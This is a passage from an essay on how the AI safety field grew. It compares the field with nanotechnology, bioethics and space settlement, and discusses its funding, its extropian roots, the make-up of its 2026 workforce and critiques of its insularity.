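Drexler's supporters may have made things worse for themselves. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, identified two habits that advocates of nanotechnology shared with advocates of cryonics. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, whose help they needed. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether this had made much difference, and he was right to be, because Yudkowsky had both habits and his field still grew. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds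 of blog posts and a very long Harry Potter story before his institute had published much research, and he was often scornful of academic AI.

A simpler explanation is that chemists doubted molecular assemblers would work. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether anyone could build them, or when. There was also little consensus about AI in 2005, but by 2015 neural networks were improving every year and sceptics had to keep revising their opinions. Drexler's critics saw no progress on assemblers that would have made them revise theirs.

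The source of the money probably mattered as much. Government agencies paid for nanotechnology and asked established scientists what to fund. Early donors to AI safety, such as Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype, had read Yudkowsky or met him and could ignore his lack of a degree. By the time governments took an interest in AI safety, private donors had supported a group of specialists for years.

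People seeking money in the two fields also had opposite incentives to talk about danger. In nanotechnology, a chemist who wanted a grant had good reason to keep quiet about gray goo, while in AI the people asking for money often gave the warnings themselves. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that the technology was dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it. Critics may find this argument convenient, but it gave both companies reasons to hire people who worried about AI.

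The closest parallel among Muehlhauser's cases is bioethics. From the 1960s, doctors faced new moral questions, such as those raised by heart transplants. Most doctors had little wish to spend time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers were willing to, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million in early funding. When courts and government commissions later needed experts, bioethicists were ready. Most AI researchers similarly left the dangers of superintelligence to outsiders for about fifteen years. When governments began asking about those dangers in 2023, the outsiders and the people they had trained were among the few who had worked on them full-time.

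Space settlement followed neither pattern, and the extropians mostly had no part in it. The L5 Society merged with a larger group in 1987, before *Extropy* existed. Jeff Bezos, who founded Blue Origin in 2000, studied at Princeton, where O'Neill taught, and has promoted O'Neill's floating habitats. Musk was involved with the Mars Society, a campaign for settling Mars, before he founded SpaceX in 2002. Thiel's fund invested $20 million in SpaceX in 2008, so he backed both rockets and AI safety, but that link is again a shared acquaintance.

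Theories about winning over scholars explain little about companies like these. Musk needed rockets that worked and customers with satellites to launch, but he did not need a university department to accept his ideas about Mars.

Nanotechnology and AI safety expose a different gap in the theories. Mullins starts with researchers, and Frickel and Gross start with discontented high-status scholars, but nanotechnology and AI safety both began as movements among people outside the relevant science. Granqvist and Laurila criticise research on intellectual movements for the same gap. They argue that outsiders can help a field get started by making the public and politicians receptive to it, even if scientists later disown the outsiders.

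### Who works on AI safety in 2026

Published estimates put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at a little over a thousand in 2025, and it has almost certainly grown since. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists the main groups as researchers working on alignment (giving AI systems the right goals), interpretability (understanding their inner workings), evaluation (testing what they can do), control (limiting the damage if they misbehave) and governance (designing rules for the companies that build them). Their employers include AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes.

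Very few of these people ever subscribed to the Extropians list, and many were children when it was busy. Of those who did subscribe, Hanson is a critic of the field and Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2024 Yudkowsky's old institute decided to put public communication ahead of technical research. The early members still influence which questions people ask, but machine-learning researchers now do most of the technical work.

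Newcomers to AI safety still tend to arrive by a route familiar to 1990s extropians. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how the community grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. University departments are not among the main mechanisms they study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Whereas Mullins's students learned from a professor in a laboratory, many AI safety researchers have learned from a forum and a short fellowship, then gone straight to a company.

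The extropians were only one source of the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the field's intellectual roots, along with the ethics of technology and safety engineering, which grew out of the study of industrial accidents. Some work in the field, such as testing whether a medical AI fails on unusual patients, would exist without the extropians.

*Whose Safety?* gives transhumanism much more weight. Following Gebru and Torres, it connects AI safety to eugenics and argues that this is why the field does not treat racism as a catastrophe worth addressing. AI safety does descend partly from transhumanism, but that history can't show why a researcher in 2026 chooses one problem over another. The paper's criticism of the field's priorities is stronger. AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers would make them hold back a model, and *Whose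 Safety?* argues that the field's idea of catastrophe has shaped them. If so, the people who define "catastrophic" have a good deal of power over which harms the frameworks cover.

Transhumanists were one influence among many on research into the rights of AI systems. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, counts them alongside science fiction, animal ethics, environmental ethics, law and several other sources. Although the philosopher Hilary Putnam was writing about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, Harris found that academic interest grew quickly only in recent years. Harris also found that researchers often seemed not to know about one another's work, which was the opposite of the problem in AI safety, where the early members knew one another very well.

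That closeness remains a worry. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues, who found a tight network that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and risks groupthink. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check their claims. The Extropians tried to solve a similar problem in 1993 by letting subscribers trade shares in one another's reputations.
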